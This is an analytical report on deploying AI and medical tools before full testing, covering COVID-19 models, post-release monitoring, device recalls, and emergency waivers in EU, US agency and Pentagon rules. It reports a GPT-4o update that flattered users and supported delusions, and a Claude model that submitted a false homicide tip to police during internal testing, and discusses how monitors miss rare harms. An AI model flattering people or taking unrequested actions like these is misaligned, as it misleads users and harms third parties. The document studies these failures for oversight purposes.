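Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan then tested the index on 392 hospital stays for COVID-19 and found an AUC of 0.79. That is well above chance, and well above the 0.63 that a team including Singh found for Epic's sepsis model. The index could identify small groups of patients at especially high or low risk, but it missed too many others to work well as an early warning system, its most obvious use. The hospitals could not have known this when they started using it. The test was fairly quick because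 the hospital's records already held the scores and outcomes, and the team's first results, from a smaller group, appeared that spring.

Researchers were also publishing new models faster than anyone could check them. By 7 April 2020, less than a month after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues had found 66, which they reviewed in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (2020). Of these, 47 were for diagnosing COVID-19, 16 predicted how patients would fare, and 3 predicted who in the general population would need hospital care. They rated every model at high or unclear risk of bias and recommended none for use.

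The models' reported scores were often close to perfect. One model that predicted severe disease in children had a perfect score, but its developers had data on only 105 patients, 8 of them severely ill, and tested it on the same data they had used to build it. With so few cases, software can easily find a pattern that fits all of them by chance, which is called overfitting. Another model had an AUC of 0.996 for recognizing COVID-19 on lung scans, but the scans with the disease came from China and those without it from the United States. The model could have scored well by telling the two countries' scans apart.

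Many developers also left out patients who were still in hospital when the study ended. In a fast-moving outbreak, this removes most of the long illnesses and leaves the quick deaths and recoveries. Developers then test the model on the easier cases, so its score gives little indication of how well it works for the patients doctors are most unsure about.

More time didn't solve the problem. The final version of *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, accepted in July 2022, covered 731 models but had narrowed its focus to the 606 that predicted who would catch COVID-19 or how ill they would become. It rated 545 of these at high risk of bias, 32 at unclear risk and only 29 at low risk. The most common flaw was too small a sample, which affected 408 models.

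Models that read chest X-rays and CT scans did no better. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) searched for papers from January to early October 2020 and judged 415 relevant. After reading the full texts and removing papers that described their methods too poorly, they examined 61 in detail and concluded that none of the models was fit for clinical use. The journal version, which Healthcare in Europe reported on, covered 62 studies and reached the same conclusion.

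Of the 61 papers, 45 had a high risk of bias in how they chose patients. About half used public image collections that anyone could add to, so researchers often couldn't confirm that a "COVID-19" image came from someone with the disease. Some used images of children as the healthy comparison group. Roberts explained that such a model could only usefully tell children from adults, since children were much less likely to have COVID-19. In 47 papers, the developers tested the model only on data from the source they had used to build it. One team tested its model on what it thought was outside data, but the collection included the images used for training.

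These reviews are a reason to be cautious when estimating *p*, the chance that a system works. The earlier example assumed 80% for the hospital's model, but a hospital that picked a published COVID-19 model in April 2020 would have had no good grounds for so high an estimate, however impressive the model's score. The reviews do not show how many patients the models harmed. Most of the models probably never reached a hospital, and although a study with a high risk of bias can't support its claims, its model may still work.

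### An admission tool that was tested and still arrived in time

A team at Johns Hopkins showed that developers could do much better during the pandemic. *Multisite implementation of a workflow-integrated machine learning system* (Hinson, Klein et al., 2022) describes the tool they built to help emergency doctors decide whether to admit patients with known or suspected COVID-19. It estimated each patient's risk of needing critical care within 24 hours and hospital care within 72 hours, and converted these estimates into a risk level from 1 to 10.

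The team trained the models on two-thirds of 21,452 visits to five emergency departments between March and mid-November 2020 and tested them on the rest. It then checked them on 15,670 later visits, the first 4,322 of which formed a silent trial.

The AUC for critical care fell from 0.91 on the old records to 0.85 in the silent trial, and the AUC for hospital care fell from 0.89 to 0.80. The team judged this good enough to continue, and the scores held steady or rose slightly once doctors could see the results. If the scores had fallen to 0.5 in the silent trial, as they did for the kidney model in Toronto, the team would have found out before the tool influenced anyone's care.

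The silent trial also delayed the tool very little. It began at all five sites on 25 November. Doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital could see the tool 13 days later, and the last site switched it on in February. Over the whole silent period, 406 patients needed critical care, compared with about 25 who needed a ventilator in COViage's test.

Several choices made this possible. The silent trial needed no new equipment and no extra work from doctors, because the hospitals' records already contained the data and the tool ran inside software the doctors already used. The team included patients with suspected COVID-19 because doctors often have to decide before a test result comes back, and this also provided far more cases to learn from. The models relied mainly on direct signs of illness, such as breathing rate and need for oxygen, which may be why they kept working as vaccines and treatments changed.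 The team checked the models' performance frequently to confirm that they still worked.

The tool still came too late for the first wave. Doctors first saw it six months after CLEWICU's authorization, mostly because the team had spent more than eight months collecting data. Other hospitals would have had to retrain and retest it on their own patients.

It is also uncertain whether the tool saved lives. Among patients at the two highest risk levels, deaths within 24 hours fell from 6.7% before the tool to 2.9% after it. But treatment for COVID-19 also changed over that period, and the study had no control group, so Hinson and colleagues did not credit the tool with the improvement. The five sites switched the tool on at different times anyway, so choosing the order at random would have taken little extra effort and allowed a fair comparison between sites that had the tool and sites still waiting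 for it.

### England's exam grades

The best-known algorithm rushed into use in 2020 graded school students in England. In March, the government cancelled exams there, including A-levels, which largely decide who gets into which university. The exams regulator, Ofqual, had about five months to find another way to grade students. It asked teachers to estimate each student's grade and rank the students in each subject. A statistical formula, much simpler than machine learning, then assigned grades based mainly on the ranking and the school's results in earlier years.

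Ofqual tested several versions of its formula on the 2019 results. But teachers hadn't ranked students in 2019, so Ofqual ranked them by their actual exam marks. That made the formula look more accurate than it could be in 2020, when the rankings would depend on teachers' judgement. Ofqual also had few outside checks. In April 2020 the Royal Statistical Society offered two experts, but they objected to the confidentiality agreement Ofqual wanted them to sign.

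About 39% of the A-level grades students received on 13 August were lower than their teachers' estimates. A strong student could lose a grade because earlier students at the same school had done badly. The formula also tended to favour students at private schools, where very small classes are more common, because it gave more weight to teachers' estimates in those classes. After protests, the government and Ofqual dropped the formula on 17 August and let students keep whichever grade was higher, the teacher's or the formula's.

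People caught this failure within four days because every student received a result and had a good idea of what to expect. A patient whom a deterioration model wrongly rates as safe has no such expectation to check the rating against. Some students still lost university places during those four days, and not all of them got their places back that year. The teachers' estimates used as a replacement were too generous. About 38% of A-level grades were A or A*, compared with about 25% the year before.

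Ofqual could have run something like a silent trial by sending a sample of schools their draft grades in July. Head teachers would then have had weeks to point out the students whose results made no sense.

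## What does monitoring after release miss?

Most AI tools on a fast track would fail less visibly than Ofqual's formula did, yet fast tracks usually depend on finding problems after release. In the National Academies' *The Food and Drug Administration's Emergency Use Authorization* (2021), Patrizia Cavazzoni, who then ran the FDA's drug centre, is reported as saying that an emergency use authorization requires less data than full approval but more surveillance afterwards.

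In the earlier decision rule, the value of this promise depends on *D*, the time until someone stops a bad system. For the hospital, *D* had to be under about 10 weeks.

### Reports that depend on someone noticing

FDA's *Adverse Event Reporting for Medical Devices Under Emergency Use Authorization (EUA)* (2026) explains that an EUA for a device generally requires its manufacturer to follow the FDA's ordinary reporting rules. The manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries that its device may have caused, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause them. It has 30 calendar days to report, or 5 if action is needed to prevent a risk of substantial harm to public health. Under FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, hospitals have 10 working days to report a device-related death to the FDA and the manufacturer, or a serious injury to the manufacturer. The FDA encourages patients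 and individual clinicians to report but doesn't require them to.

All these deadlines start when the company or hospital becomes aware of the event. A manufacturer could therefore report a death on time a year after it happened. Somebody also has to connect the harm with the device, which is easy when a ventilator stops working. But if the deterioration model rates a patient as safe and the patient then gets worse, staff on a ward full of very ill people may attribute the decline to the disease alone.

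The FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)* says that device reports alone can't show how common a problem is or what caused it. Many events go unreported, nobody verifies that the device was responsible, and the FDA doesn't know how often people use the device.

Suppose 200 of a hospital's 1,000 outbreak patients deteriorate. The nurses' points score would miss 60 of them, a good model 40 and a bad model 80. If staff recognize and report one miss in 20, the FDA would receive two reports about the good model or four about the bad one. But if staff report one miss in 10, it would also receive four about the good model. Few people would file a device report about a paper chart, so the FDA would probably receive no reports about the points score, and the good model could look worse than the score even though it misses fewer patients.

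The hospital could learn much more from its own records. If its software stores every prediction and each patient's outcome, staff can calculate what share of deteriorating patients the model flagged. After 100 such patients, a result of 80% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, which is small enough to tell the good model from the bad one. Collecting 100 cases would take 500 admissions during the outbreak, but 5,000 at the usual deterioration rate of 2%. The hospital would also have to keep calculating the points score for the same patients to know whether the model was an improvement on it.

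### What recalls of AI devices reveal

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by the end of August 2024, mostly through its ordinary routes. Companies had recalled 43 of them, and the median time from authorization to recall was 458 days. A recall doesn't always remove a product from use, since the company may be able to correct it.

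The team searched for reports about each device in the FDA's database and in safety notices from 18 European countries. It found none for 826 devices, including 22 of the 43 that companies had recalled. Anyone watching these two sources would have had no warning about roughly half the recalled devices, although the team searched by product and company name and may have missed some reports. The lack of reports about the other 804 is hard to interpret, because they may have worked well, had few users or failed without anyone reporting it.

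Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 AI-enabled devices in November 2024 and found that 60 had been recalled, some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. About 43% of these recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. When the study ended, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

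This many early recalls could mean that companies find faults quickly, or that the tests before clearance miss faults that soon appear when the devices are used on patients. Lee and colleagues favour the second explanation. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for the type of company, the period of clearance and the medical specialty.

Ren and colleagues' evidence on this point is weaker. Companies had recalled 2.6% of devices with a clinical performance study, compared with 7.8% of those without one and 7.2% of the 180 for which this information was missing. After adjustment for other differences, missing information was associated with a 39% higher recall rate, but the data were compatible with anything from a 16% lower rate to a rate 3.5 times as high.

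Recall counts also depend on how many people use a device and could notice its faults. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too soon. But these companies may also have more customers, who would find more faults even if the devices were equally good. Separating the two explanations would require a count of users.

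Monitoring does have one clear advantage over a test on old records, because it can reveal how people really use a device. Ren and colleagues found usage problems, such as people not using the software as its manufacturer expected, in the records of 12 recalled devices. No other kind of problem was as common.

But neither recalls nor reports show whether patients do better with a device than without it. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found reported clinical performance studies for only 13 of the 43 recalled devices. Another paper's title gives the broader figures: *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring tests on new patients before clearance, or granting clearances that lapse unless the company supplies confirmatory data.

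### Confirmatory studies that came late

The FDA has required such data for drugs for decades. Its accelerated approval programme, which began in 1992, lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a measure, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company must usually then complete a confirmatory study to show that patients live longer or better.

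*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns*, a 2022 review by the health department's Office of Inspector General, found that 104 of the programme's 278 accelerated approvals still had unfinished confirmatory studies. Many of the 104 were recent, but 35 were past their original completion dates, one by nearly 12 years.

Finished studies also often failed to show that a drug helped patients. In *JAMA* in 2024, Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. Confirmatory studies had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of them. Yet the FDA had given 29 full approval, at least 9 without such evidence. Companies had withdrawn another 10, and 7 remained unresolved after a median of 6.3 years.

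Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, shows how early approval can undermine the study meant to confirm that a drug works. The FDA approved it in February 2011. By then the company had begun a confirmatory study, but it struggled to recruit American women, who could get the drug without risking a placebo. About three-quarters of the 1,708 participants came from other countries. In 2019 the company reported that the study had failed, with 11.0% of women on the drug giving birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% on placebo. The drug's owner then argued that the participants were too unlike American patients for the result to settle whether the drug worked. The FDA did not finish withdrawing its approval until April 2023.

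In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a company have its confirmatory study under way before approval, and required companies to report progress about every six months. The law also simplified the procedure for withdrawing a drug and made it an offence not to pursue the study diligently. Starting the study earlier probably matters most, because it lets researchers recruit patients before the drug goes on general sale. But the FDA can decide not to require an early start, and a company can still run a weak study on time.

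Europe's drug regulator has a similar arrangement, called conditional marketing authorization, under which it accepts less complete data if the company supplies more later. At the workshop the National Academies summarized, Emer Cooke, the regulator's head, said the emergency and conditional routes had worked better for COVID-19 vaccines than for treatments, mainly because the vaccine trials were better. Cooke also warned that monitoring takes a lot of staff time. An agency that speeds up approval of many products at once may therefore have too few staff to monitor them.

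### An update that flattered its users

A developer can sometimes detect a problem in a general AI model much faster, because millions of people start using it at once. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

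In one stage of training, OpenAI trains a model to produce responses that score well on several measures. For this update, it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour responses that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that adding the ratings, together with other changes, weakened the measure that had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and a small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

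The update reached all users on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from its monitoring and user feedback that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the standing instructions it gives the model. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The first remedy came about three days after the release began, and full withdrawal took about five. VentureBeat (2025) reported widespread complaints that the model was too agreeable and even supported delusions.

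Few systems will offer better conditions for monitoring. The behaviour appeared in ordinary conversations, users could recognize it and share examples, and OpenAI could replace the model for everybody. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If the update had led one in 100,000 of them to do something harmful, that would have been 5,000 people. Nobody knows the real number, and people who believed the model when it supported their delusions had little reason to complain.

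The small trial before release also collected feedback from real users, but the results were misleading because users liked the model's sycophancy. Testers could have checked for it directly with little effort by describing a series of bad plans to the model and counting how often it praised them. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials looked good.

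### A false tip that took 81 days to reach the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, disclosed a failure that nobody had noticed for weeks. Its Claude Haiku 4.5 model had been inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages. On a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, it filled in a tip form and claimed to have seen someone "matching the description". The page contained no description of a suspect, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms.

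The model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police 9 days after that, on 7 October, according to the police statement in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable.

The harm was small because the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned this only when they searched their records after Anthropic called. The tip carried no name or contact details, and nothing in it showed that an AI had written it. Anthropic could tell which model had written the tip, but nobody there noticed it for ten weeks.

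This happened during the company's own testing, where it controlled the model and the records. A developer may take longer to find a similar action by a model that a customer is running. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has since switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". Developers who want to use monitoring in place of a test should also confirm before release that it is reliable, for instance by planting known failures and measuring how many it finds and how quickly.

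### What an outside monitor can see

A regulator or independent researcher usually sees less than the developer. The developer of a hosted chatbot can scan conversations for signs of harm, within the limits of its privacy promises. Outsiders mostly depend on what users publish and what the company chooses to share. Limiting their access makes sense because people discuss their health, finances and families with these systems. But it also means an outside monitor may hear about embarrassing answers long before dangerous ones, since somebody who asks for help with a crime is unlikely to post the reply.

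A conversation also rarely shows what happened next. If a fraudster uses a model to write a convincing letter in a bank's name, the developer may see an ordinary request. The victim sees the letter but doesn't know that an AI wrote it. Someone would need records from both the developer and the victim to connect the request to the fraud.

Developers of open-weight models get even less information, because anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own computers. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer may never see any of their conversations. If a serious fault emerges, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't switch off the old copies. For these models, *D* may have no upper limit.

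Even a monitor with full access can miss rare harms. If reviewers check 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and find nothing dangerous, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A service with 500 million conversations a week could still have up to 150,000 dangerous ones each week. To rule out a rate above one in 10 million with the same confidence, reviewers would have to check about 30 million conversations without missing anything.

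Only software can search on that scale, and it has to search the right records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an automated search of about 141,000 test transcripts missed an incident from January 2026, and the company did not find it until August.

### Which harms appear soon enough?

Monitoring works best for harms that are frequent, easy to recognize and reversible. The times below are rough judgements rather than measurements:

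| Harm | Who would notice | How soon | Could monitoring replace a test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital model stops producing predictions | Ward staff | Hours | Yes, if they can return to the points score |
| Nurses get too many false alarms | Ward staff | Days | Yes, if they count the alarms |
| A hospital model misses too many patients | The hospital | Weeks | Only if it compares every prediction with the outcome |
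| A chatbot flatters its users | Some users | Days | Partly, but a quick test is safer |
| A tool wrongly tells people they are healthy | Often nobody | Months, or never | No |
| A model helps someone commit fraud | The victim | Weeks, or never | No |
| A model helps someone make a biological weapon | Everyone | After an attack | No |

Medical tests can also give false reassurance. Shuren, who had called the FDA's antibody test policy flawed, told the National Academies workshop that poor tests for current infections had reached the market too. Companies had to recheck, redesign or remove them, Shuren said. Shuren wanted a central laboratory service to check tests before they go on sale, in emergencies and at other times.

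Monitoring helps against biological weapons only if it detects attempts before they succeed. A developer might spot a suspicious series of requests and close the account. But it would have to catch nearly every serious attempt, and it could learn that it had missed one only from the attack itself. Monitoring can therefore supplement pre-release tests of whether a model can help build such weapons, but not replace them.

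A fast response isn't enough if too many people are exposed before anyone acts. A bad update used on one ward for five days would affect a few dozen patients, whereas the GPT-4o update affected hundreds of millions of people in the same time. Developers that want to rely on monitoring should therefore start with few enough users that any harm done before the developer can respond would be acceptable.

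The hospital could reasonably rely on monitoring to measure false alarms, but not to measure the model's performance on rare groups of patients. If 3% of patients have a blood disorder, about 30 of 1,000 patients admitted during the outbreak would have it, and perhaps six of those would deteriorate. If the model missed all six, its overall catch rate would fall by only two or three percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Before switching the model on, the hospital could instead run it on the records of several hundred past patients with the disorder.

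## Which AI rules already let officials waive or postpone testing?

A hospital that decides to use its model early may also need legal permission. Lawmakers and officials have written emergency exceptions into some AI rules. The European Union has one for high-risk systems, the US government has one for AI that its agencies use, and the Pentagon has one for autonomous weapons.

### Europe's exception for high-risk systems

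The EU AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it helps keep certain regulated products safe, or if it serves one of a list of sensitive purposes such as policing, hiring or dispatching ambulances. The company behind it must normally complete a conformity assessment before anyone sells or uses it. For the listed purposes, the company does this assessment itself, except that some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, need an outside body to do it.

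Article 46 of the EU AI Act lets a country allow an AI system into use before its conformity assessment is complete. Suppose a flood has overwhelmed a region's emergency call centre, and a company offers software that ranks callers by how urgently they need an ambulance. Under paragraph 1, the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act in that country, may authorize the software if it receives a justified request and there are "exceptional reasons" of public security, the protection of life and health, environmental protection, or the protection of key industrial and infrastructural assets. The authorization covers only that country and lasts for a limited period while the company completes the assessment, which it must do "without undue delay".

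The European Commission's *Recital 130* explains that getting new technology quickly may be crucial for people's safety, the environment or society as a whole. The permitted grounds do not include competition with other companies or countries.

Paragraph 2 lets police and civil protection authorities use the system without prior permission if the situation is urgent for exceptional reasons of public security, or if there is a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety. They must then request permission during or after the use, without undue delay. A civil protection authority could switch on the call-ranking software on the night of the flood and request permission afterward. Article 46 sets no fixed deadline for the request, but another part of the Act gives police at most 24 hours to make one when they use live facial recognition in public places.

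If the authority refuses permission, the police must stop at once and discard all the results. Discarding them doesn't undo an arrest that followed from a facial match, and it may destroy the records needed to work out how often the system was wrong.

The strictest condition, in paragraph 3, is that the authority may grant permission only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, which cover risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Article 46 therefore lets the company finish the conformity assessment later, but the system must still meet the requirements from the start. The authority has to reach its conclusion before that assessment is finished, and Article 46 doesn't specify how much evidence the authority needs. An authority with few technical staff might rely largely on the company's own claims.

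Because of this condition, the emergency route could involve more outside scrutiny of the call-ranking software than the ordinary route, in which the company would do its own assessment and no authority would have to agree beforehand. A company in a hurry might do better to speed up that assessment than to ask for an exception.

The authority must also tell the Commission and the other member states about each authorization, although it may leave out sensitive details of police operations. Under paragraph 4, an authorization granted under paragraph 1 counts as justified if nobody objects within 15 calendar days. If another country objects, or the Commission thinks the authorization breaks EU law or rests on an unfounded view of the system, paragraph 5 requires the Commission to consult the country concerned, hear from the companies and decide. Under paragraph 6, the national authority must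 withdraw an authorization that the Commission finds unjustified. But Article 46 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision and doesn't suspend the authorization in the meantime, so the flood could be over before the Commission rules on the software.

The hospital's model would probably not qualify, because paragraph 7 excludes products, including medical devices, that certain other EU laws cover, and leaves them to the exceptions in those laws. Under the EU's medical device regulation, a national authority can allow a device that has not completed its assessment if using it is in the interest of public health or of patients' safety or health.

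### An exception without a rule

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, made 43 amendments to the AI Act. None of them changed Article 46, but they postponed the underlying requirements for high-risk systems. These were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

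The delay covers only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk AI. Article 46 is in the fifth section, so it took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned. But the requirement that Article 46 lets officials waive doesn't apply until December 2027. Until then, a company can sell its call-ranking software without a conformity assessment, whether or not there is a flood, and has no reason to apply under Article 46.

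The EU justified the delay by saying that technical standards were late, countries had been slow to set up their authorities, and keeping the original date would sharply raise companies' costs. None of these is an emergency, yet the delay relaxes the rules for every high-risk system at once, not just for one system in one country as Article 46 does.

Systems already on sale get even more time. If a company has lawfully sold one copy before the new date, it can keep selling the same version without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A company that sold its call-ranking software to one region in November 2027 could therefore sell the same version to other regions for more than two years without an assessment.

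The amendments also left unclear who would grant some emergency authorizations. They made the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, the only supervisor of certain systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If one of these systems needed an emergency authorization, the AI Office would presumably grant it, and the Commission would then review a decision by its own staff. Article 46 still provides only for authorizations within a single country, which suits a national authority better than an EU one.

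In a more useful change, the European Union has extended pre-sale testing in real-world conditions to medical devices and some other regulated products. The Act already allowed such testing for the listed purposes, under a testing plan. For a company that lacks evidence in an emergency, a planned test on real users may be better than an exception, because it produces the missing evidence.

### Waivers for US government agencies

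The White House Office of Management and Budget sets rules for how US federal agencies use AI. The current rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21. They don't cover AI that is part of a national security system, and they exempt intelligence agencies from the testing requirements.

Those requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that AI used to assess patients' risk is high-impact. If the hospital belonged to the Department of Veterans Affairs, it would normally have to test the deterioration model before use, complete an impact assessment and have someone who didn't help develop the model review that assessment. It would also have to monitor the model, train staff, provide human oversight,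 offer appeals where appropriate and collect feedback.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of these requirements for a specific system. The officer must first make a written finding, based on a risk assessment of that system in its setting, that meeting the requirement would do one of two things:

- increase risks to safety or rights overall
- create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations"

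Neither ground requires an emergency. The first is similar to the rule for comparing the harm from waiting with the harm from early release. If a silent trial would take 8 of the outbreak's remaining weeks, the officer could conclude that finishing it would put more patients at risk than skipping it. The second ground doesn't require that comparison, so an agency could satisfy it by showing that a test would seriously disrupt important work, even if skipping the test exposed more people to harm.

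The officer can't delegate the decision and must consult other relevant officials, but needs no approval from outside the agency. This is a weakness, because the officer who decides when a test is too burdensome also has the job of promoting the agency's use of AI, and the agency judges the officer partly by how much AI it adopts.

The Office of Management and Budget requires the officer to report to it within 30 days of granting or revoking a waiver, giving the scope, justification and evidence. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver, as far as the law allows, or state that it has none. The officer must reassess a waiver if conditions change significantly, certify every year that it is still valid, and may revoke it at any time. But the officer can renew a waiver any number of times, and nobody has to carry out the waived test later, so a waiver granted during an outbreak could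 last for years after the outbreak ends.

Pilot programmes have a separate exemption from all the practices. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration, and the chief AI officer must certify it. Where possible, people must be able to choose whether to take part, and the agency must still follow the practices where practicable. The memorandum sets no maximum number of people or weeks. Agencies must publish summaries of waivers but not of pilots, so the public may learn less about a pilot on ten hospital wards than about a waiver for a single ward.

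The hospital could run its comparison between wards as a pilot, but the exemption doesn't require agencies to measure anything during a pilot, so an agency could finish one knowing only that the software ran and that nobody complained.

### What agencies did at the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place or stop using the AI. FedScoop asked 28 of them about the deadline (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). Most agencies' public AI inventories didn't mention waivers, and a few listed the option but hadn't used it.

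The Department of Energy was one of the few agencies with a waiver in effect. It had waived independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The department had rated the tool as not high-impact, so the tool shouldn't have needed a waiver.

The number is low partly because some agencies complied. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance details for 90 high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four others or returned them to pre-deployment. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements.

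Other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this for two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records management system. These changes may be legitimate, since an office assistant may well not be the main basis for any decision about people's rights or safety. But reclassification exempts a system from every required practice, not just those named in a waiver, and needs no yearly renewal.

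Some agencies fell short without using either route. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the monitoring plans as unfinished and the independent review as not completed. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use had not met all the requirements. Five departments (Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, and Homeland Security) neither answered nor posted an updated inventory. Homeland Security uses an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people from photographs its agents take. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's work for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution didn't accept this as an excuse, because officials had known about the deadline in advance.

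The small number of waivers therefore doesn't show that agencies rarely skip tests. An officer who grants a waiver has to justify it in writing, report it and renew it each year. An agency that misses the deadline without a waiver does none of this, so honestly seeking a waiver is more trouble unless the budget office penalizes late agencies. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that waivers could become more common as agencies refine their approach.

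### The Pentagon's waiver for autonomous weapons

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sets separate rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once someone activates them. Many of these weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before troops receive them. The Congressional Research Service notes that this is in addition to the standard weapons review. Before the second approval, the officials must confirm that testing has assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, that commanders can exercise appropriate judgement over its use, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

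In cases of "urgent military need", any of four senior officials can ask the deputy defence secretary to waive this review. The directive doesn't define that phrase, require a written finding, set an end date for waivers, or provide for publishing or revoking them.

The waiver removes the requirement that senior officials confirm the testing was good enough. The separate duties to test the weapon rigorously and carry out a legal review still apply. More then depends on the military service that wants the weapon and on the Pentagon's independent test office. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

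Such a waiver is easiest to justify when soldiers are under attack and an untried weapon could protect them, but the directive already exempts many such weapons from senior review. A system that shoots down incoming missiles or drones to defend a staffed base or crewed ship needs no such review if an operator supervises it. The waiver therefore matters mainly for other weapons, such as those that attack people or work without supervision, where a mistake is more likely to kill someone the commander didn't mean to target.

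Human Rights Watch (2023) counts the waiver among the directive's significant loopholes, but it isn't publicly known whether the Pentagon has ever used it. In 2019 a spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review (Breaking Defense, 2023). Either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for a review, or the Pentagon had waived the review for any that did. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), Michael Horowitz, who then ran the responsible policy office, declined to comment on particular weapons. There are good reasons to keep details of a weapon secret, but the Pentagon could publish the number of waivers each year without naming any weapon.

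These rules may not last. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. Senator Ruben Gallego's office quotes the order as seeking to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and Gallego warned the Pentagon against shortening the time for testing. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 had already created a Barrier Removal Board to remove internal requirements that slow AI adoption. Shortening the standard test would matter more than the waiver, because it would affect every weapon without anyone having to show an urgent need.

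Congress could tighten these rules. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would write the senior review into law, set criteria for testing, and create a record of failures and near misses. The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to update its own directive and leave the department more discretion. Liang says it is uncertain whether the Senate text will pass the full Congress.

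The Senate approach would also give Congress control over the emergency waiver, because the Pentagon can make exceptions to its own directive but can't set aside a law unless Congress allows it. If Congress wrote the review into law without an exception, urgent military need would no longer be enough to skip it. Congress could instead keep the exception and add an end date and reporting requirements, which it now lacks.

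### How the exceptions compare

The table compares the three AI exceptions with the EUA. "None stated" means that the exception itself contains no such requirement, although other laws may impose one.

| | EUA | EU Article 46 | M-25-21 waiver | Pentagon waiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A declared emergency or threat | Exceptional reasons of security, life and health, environment or key assets | Compliance would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | Urgent military need |
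| Decision-maker | FDA, for the health secretary | National authority, which the Commission can overrule | The agency's chief AI officer | Deputy defence secretary |
| Minimum evidence | Product "may be effective" and benefits outweigh risks | Authority concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements | A written risk assessment, but no minimum performance | None stated, but the duty to test remains |
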